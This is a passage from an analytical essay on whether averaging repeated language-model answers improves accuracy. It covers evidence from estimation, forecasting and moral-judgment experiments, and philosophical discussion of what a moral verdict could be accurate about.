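| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | not reported | 27.3% → 28.7% | 52.6% → 53.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% → 79.9% | 62.5% → 38.9% | 10.1% → 11.7% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% → 80.0% | 65.0% → 41.2% | 11.7% → 8.7% | 49.3% → 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 51.7% → 28.3% | 28.2% → 25.1% | 49.8% → 50.0% |
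| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 75.6% → 77.1% | 21.4% → 20.2% | 51.8% → 52.1% |

Most of the changes are small, and with 100 questions in three of the sets and only 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, the experiment could not have detected a modest gain. The exceptions are three drops of almost 24 points on Com2Sense, which are somewhat suspicious. Voting could cause drops that large only if a model's answers split fairly evenly, but leaned toward the wrong side, on more than half of the questions. Votes that close should often change when repeated, but the majority answer on Com2Sense changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A scoring error may therefore explain part of the drop.

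Across all four sets, the majority answer was the same at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 in 97% of cases. The models usually strongly favored one answer to each question. A vote confirms that answer, so whether voting helps or hurts depends on whether the answer is right.

The same thing happens with mathematics problems, where a wrong answer could be almost any number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On the problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, a single wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of all the wrong responses, depending on the model. On harder competition problems, the range was 20% to 63%. So an answer may be wrong even when most runs produce it.

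The results on future events have a different explanation. Single answers were right about half the time, as coin tosses would be. The models answered from memory about events that happened after their training, so neither the centre of their answers nor the noise around it contained much information for averaging to recover.

### Where averaging runs helps

Some experiments have found large gains from repeated runs. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a one-cup measure. For each question, they drew thirty answers at a temperature of 1, had the model reason before each answer, and compared the median with the model's single answer at a temperature of 0. The table shows the results for four of the models on 15 container questions, which Fortuna and Bertalanič later reused. An error of 1 means that the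 answer was off by an amount equal to the true value.

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | Median of thirty | Mean of thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29.16 | 0.49 | 4,555.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 | 3.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 | 0.64 | 1,587.59 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

Taking the median greatly improved the first three models' answers but barely improved GPT-4's. For comparison, the median answer of a group of people had an error of 0.57. All ten models are now old, and the three that gained most here sometimes gave absurd answers. Their averages over thirty answers could be thousands of times too large, which requires at least one answer far larger still. Such answers have little effect on a median. Chuang and colleagues suspected that this explained the gain, but found no consistent link between the gain and the spread or lopsidedness of a model's answers.

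Taking the mean worked badly in this experiment. For GPT-3.5, the mean of thirty answers was about a hundred times as far from the truth as the single answer at temperature 0. This is consistent with the rule that a mean is at least as accurate as the answers in it are on average. The answer at temperature 0 was not one of the thirty, and the thirty were on average even less accurate than their mean.

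The same team asked the models to predict Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024. The median of the runs again gave the most accurate forecasts, but these still favoured the Democrats overall because all the runs leaned that way.

Averaging also helps in a more modern forecasting system, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. The system, built by the investment firm Bridgewater, estimates the probability of future events. It runs a language model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news separately. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the same squared distance that Ariely and colleagues used for statements about cities, so lower is better. A single run scored 0.1182 on a standard set of forecasting questions, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, about 3.6% lower.

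That difference is enough to estimate the noise. If the runs are independent given the question, averaging ten of them removes nine-tenths of the noise variance. The noise variance of a single run is therefore about 0.0047, a standard deviation of roughly seven percentage points around the system's centre. Averaging infinitely many runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. The remaining error comes partly from bias and partly from the unpredictability of the events, which no forecaster could remove.

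Some of the bias was easy to correct. Language models tend to hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. When Alur and colleagues used a fixed formula to move the averaged forecasts away from 50%, the score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Correcting this shared bias improved the score more than averaging ten runs did.

They also found that a language model is poor at combining the forecasts. When it read all ten and reasoned to a final forecast, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers. People shown their own two guesses have a similar difficulty. The model beat the mean only when it could search for more news on the points where the runs disagreed, which gave it information that none of the ten runs contained.

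The share of the error that is noise can explain why combining answers worked in some cases and failed in others. On the marble task, the weak models were so noisy that taking the median helped, while GPT-4 was steadier and gained almost nothing. The forecasting runs had some noise because each search turned up different articles, and averaging removed most of it. On the Fermi problems, most of the open models had little noise compared with their bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the highest proportion of noise on the container questions, where one model, gpt-oss-20b, cut its error by 21.7%.

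The evidence is mixed on whether better models gain less from averaging because they are steadier. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment the strongest model gained least, but on the 529 Fermi problems the most accurate of the fifteen models, again gpt-oss-20b, gained most. A better model may have less noise, less bias or both, and the benefit of averaging depends on the ratio between them. The models in these experiments are mostly weaker than today's best, so the ratio for the newest ones is uncertain.

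### Making the runs differ

People gain more from a second guess when they deliberately approach the question from a different angle. The simplest way to attempt something similar with a model is to raise the temperature. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this with four models. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the typical spread within a group of ten runs, but changed the error of the group's average by about 1% at most. The higher temperature mainly added noise, which averaging then removed.

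This also shows why a high effective number isn't valuable in itself. Adding random noise to a model's answers lowers ρ, so thirty runs count as more independent runs than before, but only because each run has become worse. More varied runs are useful only if their average is closer to the truth.

A second method is to show the model its own answer and invite it to correct mistakes. The revised answer then depends on the first, unlike the answer from a fresh run, which makes the model's situation more like a person's. After two rounds of revision, the error of the groups' averages had fallen by only 0.029 powers of ten, while single answers were typically off by about two powers of ten. Letting the runs see each other's answers did no better. After three rounds of debate in groups of five, the spread within a group had fallen by 93% but the question-level error was practically unchanged,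 so the close agreement among the final answers was not a sign of greater accuracy.

The closest equivalent of Herzog and Hertwig's dialectical bootstrapping is to give each run a different method. Fortuna and Bertalanič wrote five sets of instructions, which told the model to multiply a chain of factors, compare the quantity with something familiar, find an upper and a lower bound and take a value between them, work backwards from the units, or use only figures it could defend. In groups of five different models, this reduced the error by 4.6% compared with giving all of them the same instructions. The reduction was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the six prompt changes they tested. Still, varying the method is more promising than raising the temperature, because it can move the centre of a model's answers, which redrawing tokens cannot do, and the question-level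 error itself fell by about 10%.

### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several answers in one reply is cheaper than asking repeatedly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* compares a single estimate with five estimates given in one reply, each with the model's own weight for how likely it is. The models include the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as well as the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

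One of the paper's examples describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. These figures rise in order, with its single estimate in the middle. They look more like one opinion with a margin of error than five attempts to answer the question.

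Asking for several estimates did not consistently help. The study registered 45 tests in advance, not all of which concerned this comparison, and only one found an effect that was clearly large enough to matter by the standard set beforehand, and that effect was harmful. In that test, the prompt told the model what had happened in a story and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one raised gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task by about 4 points. The paper does not identify a cause, though part of the problem for gpt-oss-120b may be that five different estimates near the top of a scale can only spread downwards.

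In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B and three new models (Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6), the results depended a lot on the task. One task was to update a probability given new evidence. The other was to combine the success rates of two groups, which were worded in terms of either successes or failures. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| What the prompt requested | Updating a probability | Combining two groups |
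|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates made the models do worse on the first task and much better on the second. On both tasks, they did best when they worked through the arithmetic and gave one answer. The changes cannot come from noise cancelling as it does across separate runs. A request for five estimates is a different prompt from a request for one, so it can shift the centre of the model's answers in either direction. The model also produces each figure with the earlier ones in its context, so the estimates lack the one advantage that fresh runs have over human guesses, which is that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. These results therefore do not show what would happen if somebody averaged five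 separate runs of the same models.

### Crowds of different models

People usually improve a guess more by averaging it with someone else's than with another of their own. Language models show the same pattern, though weakly. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three fairly old models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B, estimate the weights of people and small objects from photographs. Each model gave 75 answers per photograph at various temperatures. Pooling one model's answers was only marginally better than using its single answer at temperature 0, and most of the improvement came from taking the median of the three models. In one photograph, two of the models guessed too low and the third too high, so the median was closer to the truth than a typical guess.

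Different models are still far from independent. On the Fermi problems, errors in runs from different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers with that correlation count as about 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups drawn from each model alone. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than repeated runs of the most accurate model.

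Different models may agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. The strings gave no reason to prefer any letter, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The measure corrects for agreement that arises only because both models favour the same letter. So two models can react alike to the same meaningless text, which makes their agreement on a real question weaker evidence than it appears. However, the experiment compared different models and does not measure how similar one model's repeated answers are.

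Weighting each model by its reliability can make an outer crowd of models more accurate. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probabilities from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for statements about events. One program learned from 160 earlier statements how much weight to give each model, then combined the models' answers to 94 later ones. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of any single model and than the simple averages that Douven tried. The program could learn the weights because the outcomes of the 160 statements were known. Weighting several models' moral answers in this way would first require a set of moral questions with known right answers.

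## What a moral verdict could be accurate about

Premise 4 is that there is a target for the centre of a model's moral answers to be near. A moral question has no answer key, but a verdict might still be right or wrong about a moral fact, the model's own settled view, what most people think, or the view that better reflection would lead to. What averaging achieves depends on which of these is the target. Steadier verdicts may be worth having even if there is no target.

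### Steady answers and accurate answers

Noise can be measured without knowing the right answer, which matters to Kahneman and colleagues because many of the judgments they study have answers that are "unknown or even unknowable". In one of their examples, software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

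Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability, which is giving the same answer again, from validity, which is giving an answer that matches the target. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as with a stopped clock, which always shows the same time and is almost always wrong.

A little algebra shows how averaging affects each. Suppose a model rates a set of moral questions on a scale, and then rates them all again in fresh runs. The correlation between the two sets of ratings, r, measures the reliability of a single run. The reliability of the average of N runs is:

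reliability of the average = N × r ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the noise has nothing to do with the target, the validity of the average is:

correlation of the average with the target = correlation of the centres with the target × √(reliability of the average)

Averaging raises only the second factor. If r is 0.5, averaging ten runs raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.91, with these results:

| Correlation of the centres with the target | One run | Average of ten runs |
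|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.28 | −0.38 |

Averaging strengthens the existing relation between the model's centres and the target. If the centres tend to be high where the right answer is low, the average tracks the right answer less well than a single run does. Anyone with enough runs can calculate the reliability, but calculating the values in the first column requires a target.

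### Confidence follows agreement

People easily mistake reliability for validity, even when they judge their own answers. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) traces this finding to a puzzle from 1975. Participants matched pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They did better than chance, and their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 53.6% for matches they called wild guesses to 65.9% for matches they thought reasonably likely to be right. It was hard to see how people who had never heard a word of Yoruba could tell which of their guesses were more likely to be right.

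For the next experiment, Koriat included many word pairs that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident when they answered wrongly. Confidence had followed the popular answer in both experiments, and in the first the popular answer was usually correct. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same with general-knowledge questions. The within-person correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.47 for questions that most people answered correctly and −0.24 for questions that most people got wrong.

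Koriat explains the pattern with a sampling account much like Vul and Pashler's. Someone facing a question with two possible answers thinks of a handful of considerations, each favouring one answer, and goes with the majority. Suppose 70% of the considerations the person could think of favour answer A, and seven come to mind. The person will choose A 87% of the time. At least six of the seven will favour A 33% of the time, but at least six will favour B only 0.4% of the time. When the person chooses B, the margin is therefore usually narrow, and the choice feels less certain. How certain the person feels is a fair guide to whether they would choose the same answer again, but it is a guide to the truth only if most of the available considerations favour the true answer.

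The pattern also appears when one person answers the same question repeatedly. Koriat (2011) had people judge five times which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. When someone usually picked the wrong line in a pair, they were more confident when they picked it than when they picked the right one.

Other experiments used questions for which the researchers assumed that no answer was correct. In *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments* (Koriat and Adiv, 2011), 41 students said seven times over two days whether they favoured or opposed 50 controversial issues, including the death penalty and legalized abortion. On average, they repeated their first answer 94% of the time. On issues where a student wavered, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 was 60 for the more frequent answer and 45 for the rarer one. *Confidence in one's social beliefs* (Koriat and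 Adiv, 2012) found a similar gap, 66 against 57, for statements such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society". Koriat and Adiv suggest that people use the coherence of the considerations that come to mind as a cue for whether a belief agrees with reality.

In *Confidence in Personal Preferences* (Koriat, 2013), people chose five times between options such as adopting a dog or a cat. They repeated their first choice 97% of the time, and were again more confident in the choice they made more often. They were also more confident when their preference was popular, although nobody would call a preference for dogs or cats mistaken.

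The claim that accuracy does not apply to attitudes was an assumption of these experiments, not a result. A moral realist would say that some of the students were wrong about the death penalty. The experiments do show that confidence behaves the same way whether or not a question has a known answer. A person's feeling that they got a moral question right is therefore weak evidence that the question has a right answer. Koriat (2024) makes the general claim that confidence monitors the reliability of choices and does not directly monitor their accuracy.

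Somebody who reads ten identical verdicts from a model could make the same mistake. The agreement is good evidence that an eleventh run would give the same verdict. It is also evidence that the verdict is right only if the model usually gets that question right, and Koriat needed an answer key to separate the questions usually answered right from those usually answered wrong.

### A moral fact

Moral realists hold that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anybody thinks. If they are right, a verdict on the nurse can be accurate in the same sense as a guess about the ox, and averaging the model's answers helps if those answers centre near the correct one.

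Moral verdicts are hard to check. At Galton's competition, somebody weighed the ox on scales that did not depend on the visitors' guesses, but nobody has a comparable instrument for checking a verdict on the nurse's lie. The only way to assess a moral judgment seems to be to make further moral judgments, which may share its bias.

A partial substitute would be to test the model on easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture somebody for fun. A model that failed would lose all credibility as a moral adviser. But passing would be little evidence that the model is right about the nurse. Its answers probably hardly vary on questions that easy, so averaging them would change little, and a model could be right about torture but biased about comforting lies. The answer key would also reflect the moral views of the people who wrote it. In a society that accepted slavery, a list of obvious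 moral truths might well have included that slavery was permissible.

Many realists reply that people do have some access to moral facts, through intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* gives examples ranging from judgments about particular cases to principles, such as the transitivity of "better than": when one thing is better than a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. When such a claim seems true on reflection, intuitionists take this as some support for it. Intuitions would then be something like readings from an imperfect instrument, which scientists take several times and average.

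### Intuitions as noisy data

The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead (2013) works out this comparison in detail, starting from a common problem in science. A scientist has some data points and wants a curve that predicts new ones. A sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through every point, but the points contain measurement errors, so the curve reproduces those errors and usually predicts badly. A straight line that slightly misses most of the points may predict much better.

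In ethics, the data points are judgments about what is right or good, and the curves are moral theories. The axes could be well-being, equality, fairness and whatever else matters. A theory that agrees with all our intuitions probably fits their errors too. Beckstead writes that the analysis of curve fitting applies to ethics literally, not just by analogy.

The method is Bayesian. Each theory gets a prior probability, which reflects how plausible it was before anyone considered the judgments. It also gets a likelihood, the probability that people would make exactly those judgments if the theory were true. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results for all the theories add up to 1, gives each theory's probability given the judgments. The likelihood depends on both the theory and how errors arise. As *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* explains, the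 noisier the intuitions are, the more one should rely on priors. One should also rely more on priors if the intuitions have a bias of unknown size or direction.

Beckstead's evidence for moral error is mostly evidence of bias, which averaging repeated answers would not remove. He cites societies' past acceptance of appalling practices, psychological research on heuristics and irrelevant influences, and contradictions among deeply held moral convictions. A slaveholder asked about slavery on ten different days would have given much the same answer each time. Beckstead therefore advises giving less weight to intuitions, judging theories by whole classes of cases instead of a few counterexamples, and giving more weight to background theory and perhaps to simplicity.

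A made-up example shows how much the assumed source of error matters. Suppose two people think, before asking the model about the nurse, that yes and no are equally likely to be right. One assumes that each run has an independent 70% chance of being right. The other assumes that the model leans towards the right answer on 70% of moral questions and towards the wrong one on the rest, and that 70% of its runs follow the lean. The table shows the probability that each should give to yes being right after seeing the model's answers.

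| Runs observed | Every run errs independently | Runs share the model's lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 70% | 58% |
| 7 yes, 3 no | 97% | 69% |
| 70 yes, 30 no | over 99.99% | 70% |

On the second assumption, ten runs raise the probability from 58% to 69%, because they reveal the model's lean better than one run does. More runs can't raise it above 70%, the share of questions on which the lean is right. The second assumption is much closer to the truth for language models, judging by the Fermi problems, where thirty runs counted as barely more than one.

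In *Revisionary intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) defends moral intuition against four charges: that intuitions contradict one another, and that culture, biological instinct, and personal interests and emotions all distort them. Huemer uses these charges to sort intuitions, and puts the most trust in those least open to suspicion. These are often abstract, formal ones, such as the transitivity of "better than". Averaging a model's verdicts, by contrast, gives them all equal weight, so a verdict based on a sound principle counts as much as one influenced by a sentimental detail about the patient.

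The main objection to the noisy-data view is that data must be about something. A thermometer reading, however noisy, is evidence of the temperature because the temperature helps cause it. In a later essay, also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer sets out why moral intuitions may be different. Parents who feel obliged to feed their children leave more descendants, which explains why the feeling is common. This explanation involves food, children and genes, but no moral obligation. People would apparently have the intuition whether or not the obligation existed, and if so, it is hard to see how the intuition could be evidence for it.

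A realist can answer that moral beliefs and moral facts are connected indirectly. Food is good for children and also helps them survive, so natural selection may have favoured some true moral beliefs without any moral fact causing them. But this answer assumes that people ought to provide what is good for children, which somebody who doubted all moral intuitions would not grant.

The objection also applies to a model, which is one step further than people are from any moral facts. To explain why a run ends in yes, one would cite the human writing in the training data, the developer's later training and the random draw of tokens. If human intuitions carry information about moral facts, some of it may have reached the model through what people wrote. Otherwise, the model has no obvious source of such information, and extra runs cannot supply it. Even on the more favourable view, ten runs are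 ten samples from one model rather than ten observations of the moral facts.

### The model's own settled view

A more modest target is the model's own settled view, meaning the verdict it tends to give. This target is the centre itself, so the average approaches it as the number of runs grows. If the centre for the nurse is 0.7, the average of ten runs will typically be about 14 percentage points away from it, the average of 100 about 5 points and the average of 1,000 about 1.5. Anyone can check the result by drawing a second large batch and comparing the averages.

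Such an estimate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model has become more tolerant of lying, or to a researcher comparing two models. One run of each model would be a poor basis for either comparison. The result holds only for the temperature and wording used, because changing either can move the centre.

But averaging is guaranteed to succeed here, so its success isn't evidence that the model's settled view is a good one. Averaging would reveal the settled view of a model trained to excuse bribery just as precisely.

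For some questions, the only thing to find is a person's settled view. If somebody chooses the dog over the cat four times out of five, it is reasonable to say that they prefer dogs and that the fifth choice was a lapse. Koriat similarly describes preferences as having a stable part, which comes from everything a person could bring to mind, and a variable part, which depends on what comes to mind that day. Averaging a person's choices isolates the stable part. The same would be true of moral verdicts if they only expressed the speaker's preferences. Even then, the average would reveal the model's preference, when the nurse was asking for advice about what to do.

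### What most people think

Human consensus is a target outside the model that researchers can measure. They could ask a sample of people the nurse's question and compare the share who say yes with the model's centre. If 60% of people said yes, a model with a centre of 0.7 would have a bias of 10 percentage points. The formula for squared error works as it does for the ox, with the survey in place of the scales.

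In the sixth and final round of Koriat's experiment on preferences, participants went through the same choices again but guessed what most of the others preferred. This question had a correct answer, whereas the question of their own preferences did not. Their confidence predicted accuracy on choices where most people guessed correctly, but was misleading where most guessed wrongly.

Choosing this target means deciding whose opinions count. Nurses, dying patients, the population of one country and the population of the world might all give different shares, and a survey cannot settle which group the model ought to match. Matching any of them would show only that the model is accurate about that group's opinions. The practices Beckstead lists as moral errors were once widely accepted, so a model that perfectly matched the consensus of the time would have endorsed them. Anyone who thinks those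 societies were mistaken, and not just different, already has some other target in mind.

### Matters of taste

Taste offers a more promising comparison, because people can be right or wrong about it without any universal truth. Someone who expects to enjoy a film and then finds it boring has wrongly predicted their own enjoyment, even though nobody can prove whether the film is good.

*The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a crowd can help with such predictions. *Taste Test* (2018), an article from Müller-Trede's business school, IESE, describes the two experiments. In the first, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the second, people watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, then watched and rated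 them a week later. In both experiments, simple averages of other participants' judgments predicted a person's taste well. According to the paper's model, the gain depends on how diverse the crowd is, how similar its tastes are to the person's, and how clearly people can tell what they like. Ten to fifteen well-chosen opinions may be enough.

The crowds in these experiments were outer crowds, but Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022) came closer to an inner one in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*. They asked 543 adults how much they would like to hang various paintings on their wall, and how much an average person would. In a second experiment, 56 students rated 24 songs in the same two ways. The average of a person's two ratings predicted other people's enjoyment better than the person's own liking did. It predicted as well as averaging the likings of about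 1.4 people for the paintings and 1.9 for the songs. But the two ratings answered different questions, so this was not plain repetition. The study left a comparison with two ratings of the person's own liking for later work.

They also examined where the improvement came from, using a formula from Müller-Trede and colleagues. Call the person who predicts the giver and the person whose enjoyment is the target the receiver, and let ρ be the correlation between their ratings across all the songs. Then:

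mean squared error = (difference between their average ratings)² + (giver's spread − ρ × receiver's spread)² + (1 − ρ²) × (receiver's spread)²

Suppose the giver's and receiver's ratings both average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and ρ is 0.4. The error is 0 + 225 + 525, or 750. If the giver then moves every rating halfway towards 50, the giver's standard deviation falls to 12.5, the middle term falls to about 6, and the error drops to about 531. The giver has learned nothing about the receiver, and the predictions are better only because people whose tastes are loosely related should not make extreme predictions about each other.

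Most of the gain that Fujisaki and colleagues could identify was of this kind. In both experiments, blending the two ratings clearly lowered the middle term but not the other two. They report that the same mechanism drives the effect in groups.

Averaging moral verdicts could succeed in the same limited way. If 60% of a population would say yes to the nurse and 40% would say no, a rating of 0.7 has a mean squared distance of 0.25 from their answers, while a plain yes has a distance of 0.40. The more moderate rating is closer to people's opinions on average, but not because it reflects any new information about lying to the dying. The taste studies establish that a judgment can have a target without a universal truth, but not that repeating one judge's answers brings them closer to that target.

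### What better reflection would endorse

The people who watched the whole film a week later knew more than when they saw the clip. A moral verdict could likewise be compared with the one somebody would give after learning more and thinking harder. *Future proof ethics* describes such an aim as making decisions "that I will later approve of, after I've done more thinking and learning". The target is more demanding in ideal observer theories and theories of extrapolated volition.

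The philosopher Simon Blackburn has used the idea of improvement to explain how moral judgments could be mistaken even if there are no moral facts. In his view, to call a lie wrong is to express an attitude towards it, not to describe a fact. But people can admire some ways of forming attitudes and distrust others. They may think it better to be informed than ignorant, and better to be sympathetic than callous. Somebody who approves of the nurse's lie can therefore ask whether they would still approve if their outlook improved. If they would not, their present attitude would be mistaken. They might, for example, change their mind after talking to families who found out about such lies.

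If Blackburn is right, premise 4 does not need moral realism. The distance between a judge's centre and the improved verdict would be the bias. But people decide what counts as an improvement by standards they already hold. Two people with different standards might each improve their views as far as their own standards allow and still disagree, and neither could then use this test to find a mistake in their own view. For a model, somebody must also choose whose standards to use. If they are the model's own, and training has corrupted them, the improved verdict may be corrupt too.

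Averaging does little to approximate the improved verdict a model would reach with more reflection. All ten runs start with the same information and none uses another's output, so their average reflects no more deliberation than a single run. That average is a good estimate of the improved verdict only if more reflection would hardly change the model's average answer. This is most plausible for questions people have already thought through, and least plausible for those where a verdict is likely to look shameful later.

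The text of the runs may be more useful than the verdicts. Of ten runs, seven might focus on the patient's comfort, two on the patient's right to know, and one on the possibility that the patient has already guessed. Reducing the runs to 0.7 discards these considerations. Someone who read all ten runs could think about a consideration that had not occurred to them, which is a small part of the reflection Blackburn has in mind.

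A researcher could partly check for this kind of bias by giving the model the strongest arguments on each side, or facts that its first answers overlooked, and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it changes a lot, the original centre was a poor estimate. If it stays the same, that is some reassurance, but the next argument might still change it, because reflection never reaches a point where the verdict can be checked against a known answer, as guesses of an ox's weight can. A persuasive but bad argument may also change the model's verdict.

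### Treating like cases alike

One argument for averaging does not assume that there is a correct verdict. Kahneman and colleagues object to noise in institutions partly because it is unfair. They cite "Refugee Roulette", a study of asylum cases assigned at random to American judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. We can see that this was unfair without knowing which applicants deserved asylum, because people with equally good claims received different treatment depending on which judge they happened to get.

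A user who asks a model for moral advice receives an answer drawn at random from those the model might give. If 1,000 nurses put the same question to a model with a centre of 0.7, about 700 will hear that the lie is permissible and 300 that it is not. Any two of them have a 42% chance of receiving opposite verdicts. If each instead receives the majority verdict of eleven runs, that chance falls to 14%, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows. Taking the majority verdict is certain to bring this benefit, whatever the truth about comforting lies and even if there is no such truth.

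Advice is less serious than an asylum decision because a nurse can ignore it. Variety in advice can also be good, as it is among film critics. But readers know that critics differ, and can read several. A nurse who asks once sees one confident answer and has no sign that the next person to ask may be told the opposite.

Making the advice more consistent leaves more people badly advised if the most common verdict is wrong. Suppose the lie is impermissible. With single runs, 30% of the nurses receive the right advice, but with a majority of eleven runs, only about 8% do. The majority procedure treats the nurses more equally by giving nearly all of them the same bad advice. Whether that is better depends on how much equal treatment matters compared with the number of nurses who are well advised, and we can't settle that by considering fairness alone.

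Fairness doesn't require averaging either. A company could draw one answer at random, store it and give it to everyone who asks. This would treat all users alike, though the answer they shared would have been chosen by luck. The advantage of taking the majority answer from many runs is that everyone gets the answer the model usually gives. Both methods treat users alike only if they ask in the same words. If one nurse writes "comforting lie" and another writes "deceive a dying patient", the model's answers may centre on a different verdict for each wording. Repeating the runs will then give each nurse a steady answer, but not necessarily the same one.

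## How a model's moral answers vary, and what steadying them changes

A model's verdict on the nurse's lie can change for three reasons. The model can give a different answer by chance when asked exactly the same question again. A new wording or a different order of options can shift the verdict, although neither should matter. New facts can change it, and often should, for example if the patient has asked to hear the truth. Averaging repeated answers to the same question removes only the effect of chance, because the wording and the facts are the same in every run.

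*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies two terms from psychology to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency between runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency between prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. A model can answer consistently across runs of one prompt but change its answer when the prompt is reworded.

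### Repeating the same question

A model's moral verdicts rarely change between identical runs. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the same 100 scenarios three times each. Depending on the model and its settings, the yes-or-no verdict changed on zero to seven scenarios. Three of the models ran at temperature 0, which partly explains the consistency.

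Models' answers vary a little more on everyday conflicts. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. At a temperature of 0.4, the verdicts differed across three identical runs for 4% to 13% of the stories, depending on the model.

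People seem to vary at least as much. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, researchers asked the same people ten times over two weeks which patient should receive the only available kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. The measures differ too much to compare closely, but the results weakly support premise 3, because a model's moral answers vary somewhat, as a person's do. The results also limit what averaging can achieve, since all three runs agreed on about nine in ten Reddit stories, which left little noise to remove.

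*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation makes people's judgments of morally equivalent cases more consistent. A model can't improve this way across fresh runs, because each run starts without the earlier answers.

### Changing what should not matter

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each story in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. The remaining versions added cues that might sway a judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table shows how often three identical runs disagreed, and how often the verdict on a rewritten story differed from the majority verdict of three runs on the original.

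| Model | Identical runs disagreed | Surface edits | Point of view | Added cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% for surface edits as mostly chance, because it lies within the 4–13% range for identical runs. But the two figures count different things. Three runs have several opportunities to disagree with each other, whereas each rewritten story received only one verdict per model. Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Then:

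chance that three runs disagree = 3p(1 − p)

chance that a fourth run differs from the majority of three = p(1 − p) × (1 + 4p(1 − p))

The share of stories on which the answer flips by chance alone is always between one third and two thirds of the share on which three runs disagree. If three runs disagree on 8.3% of stories, chance should therefore flip the answer on only about 2.8% to 5.5% of all stories. Surface edits seem to have some effect beyond chance, most clearly on GPT-4.1.

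By the same estimate, repeated runs could remove 37% to 74% of the flips after surface edits, but only 11% to 23% of those after a change in point of view. Even if the whole 8.3% counted as chance flips, they would make up about a third of the 24.3%. The calculation assumes that the rewritten stories produce no more noise than the originals, which the data do not establish.

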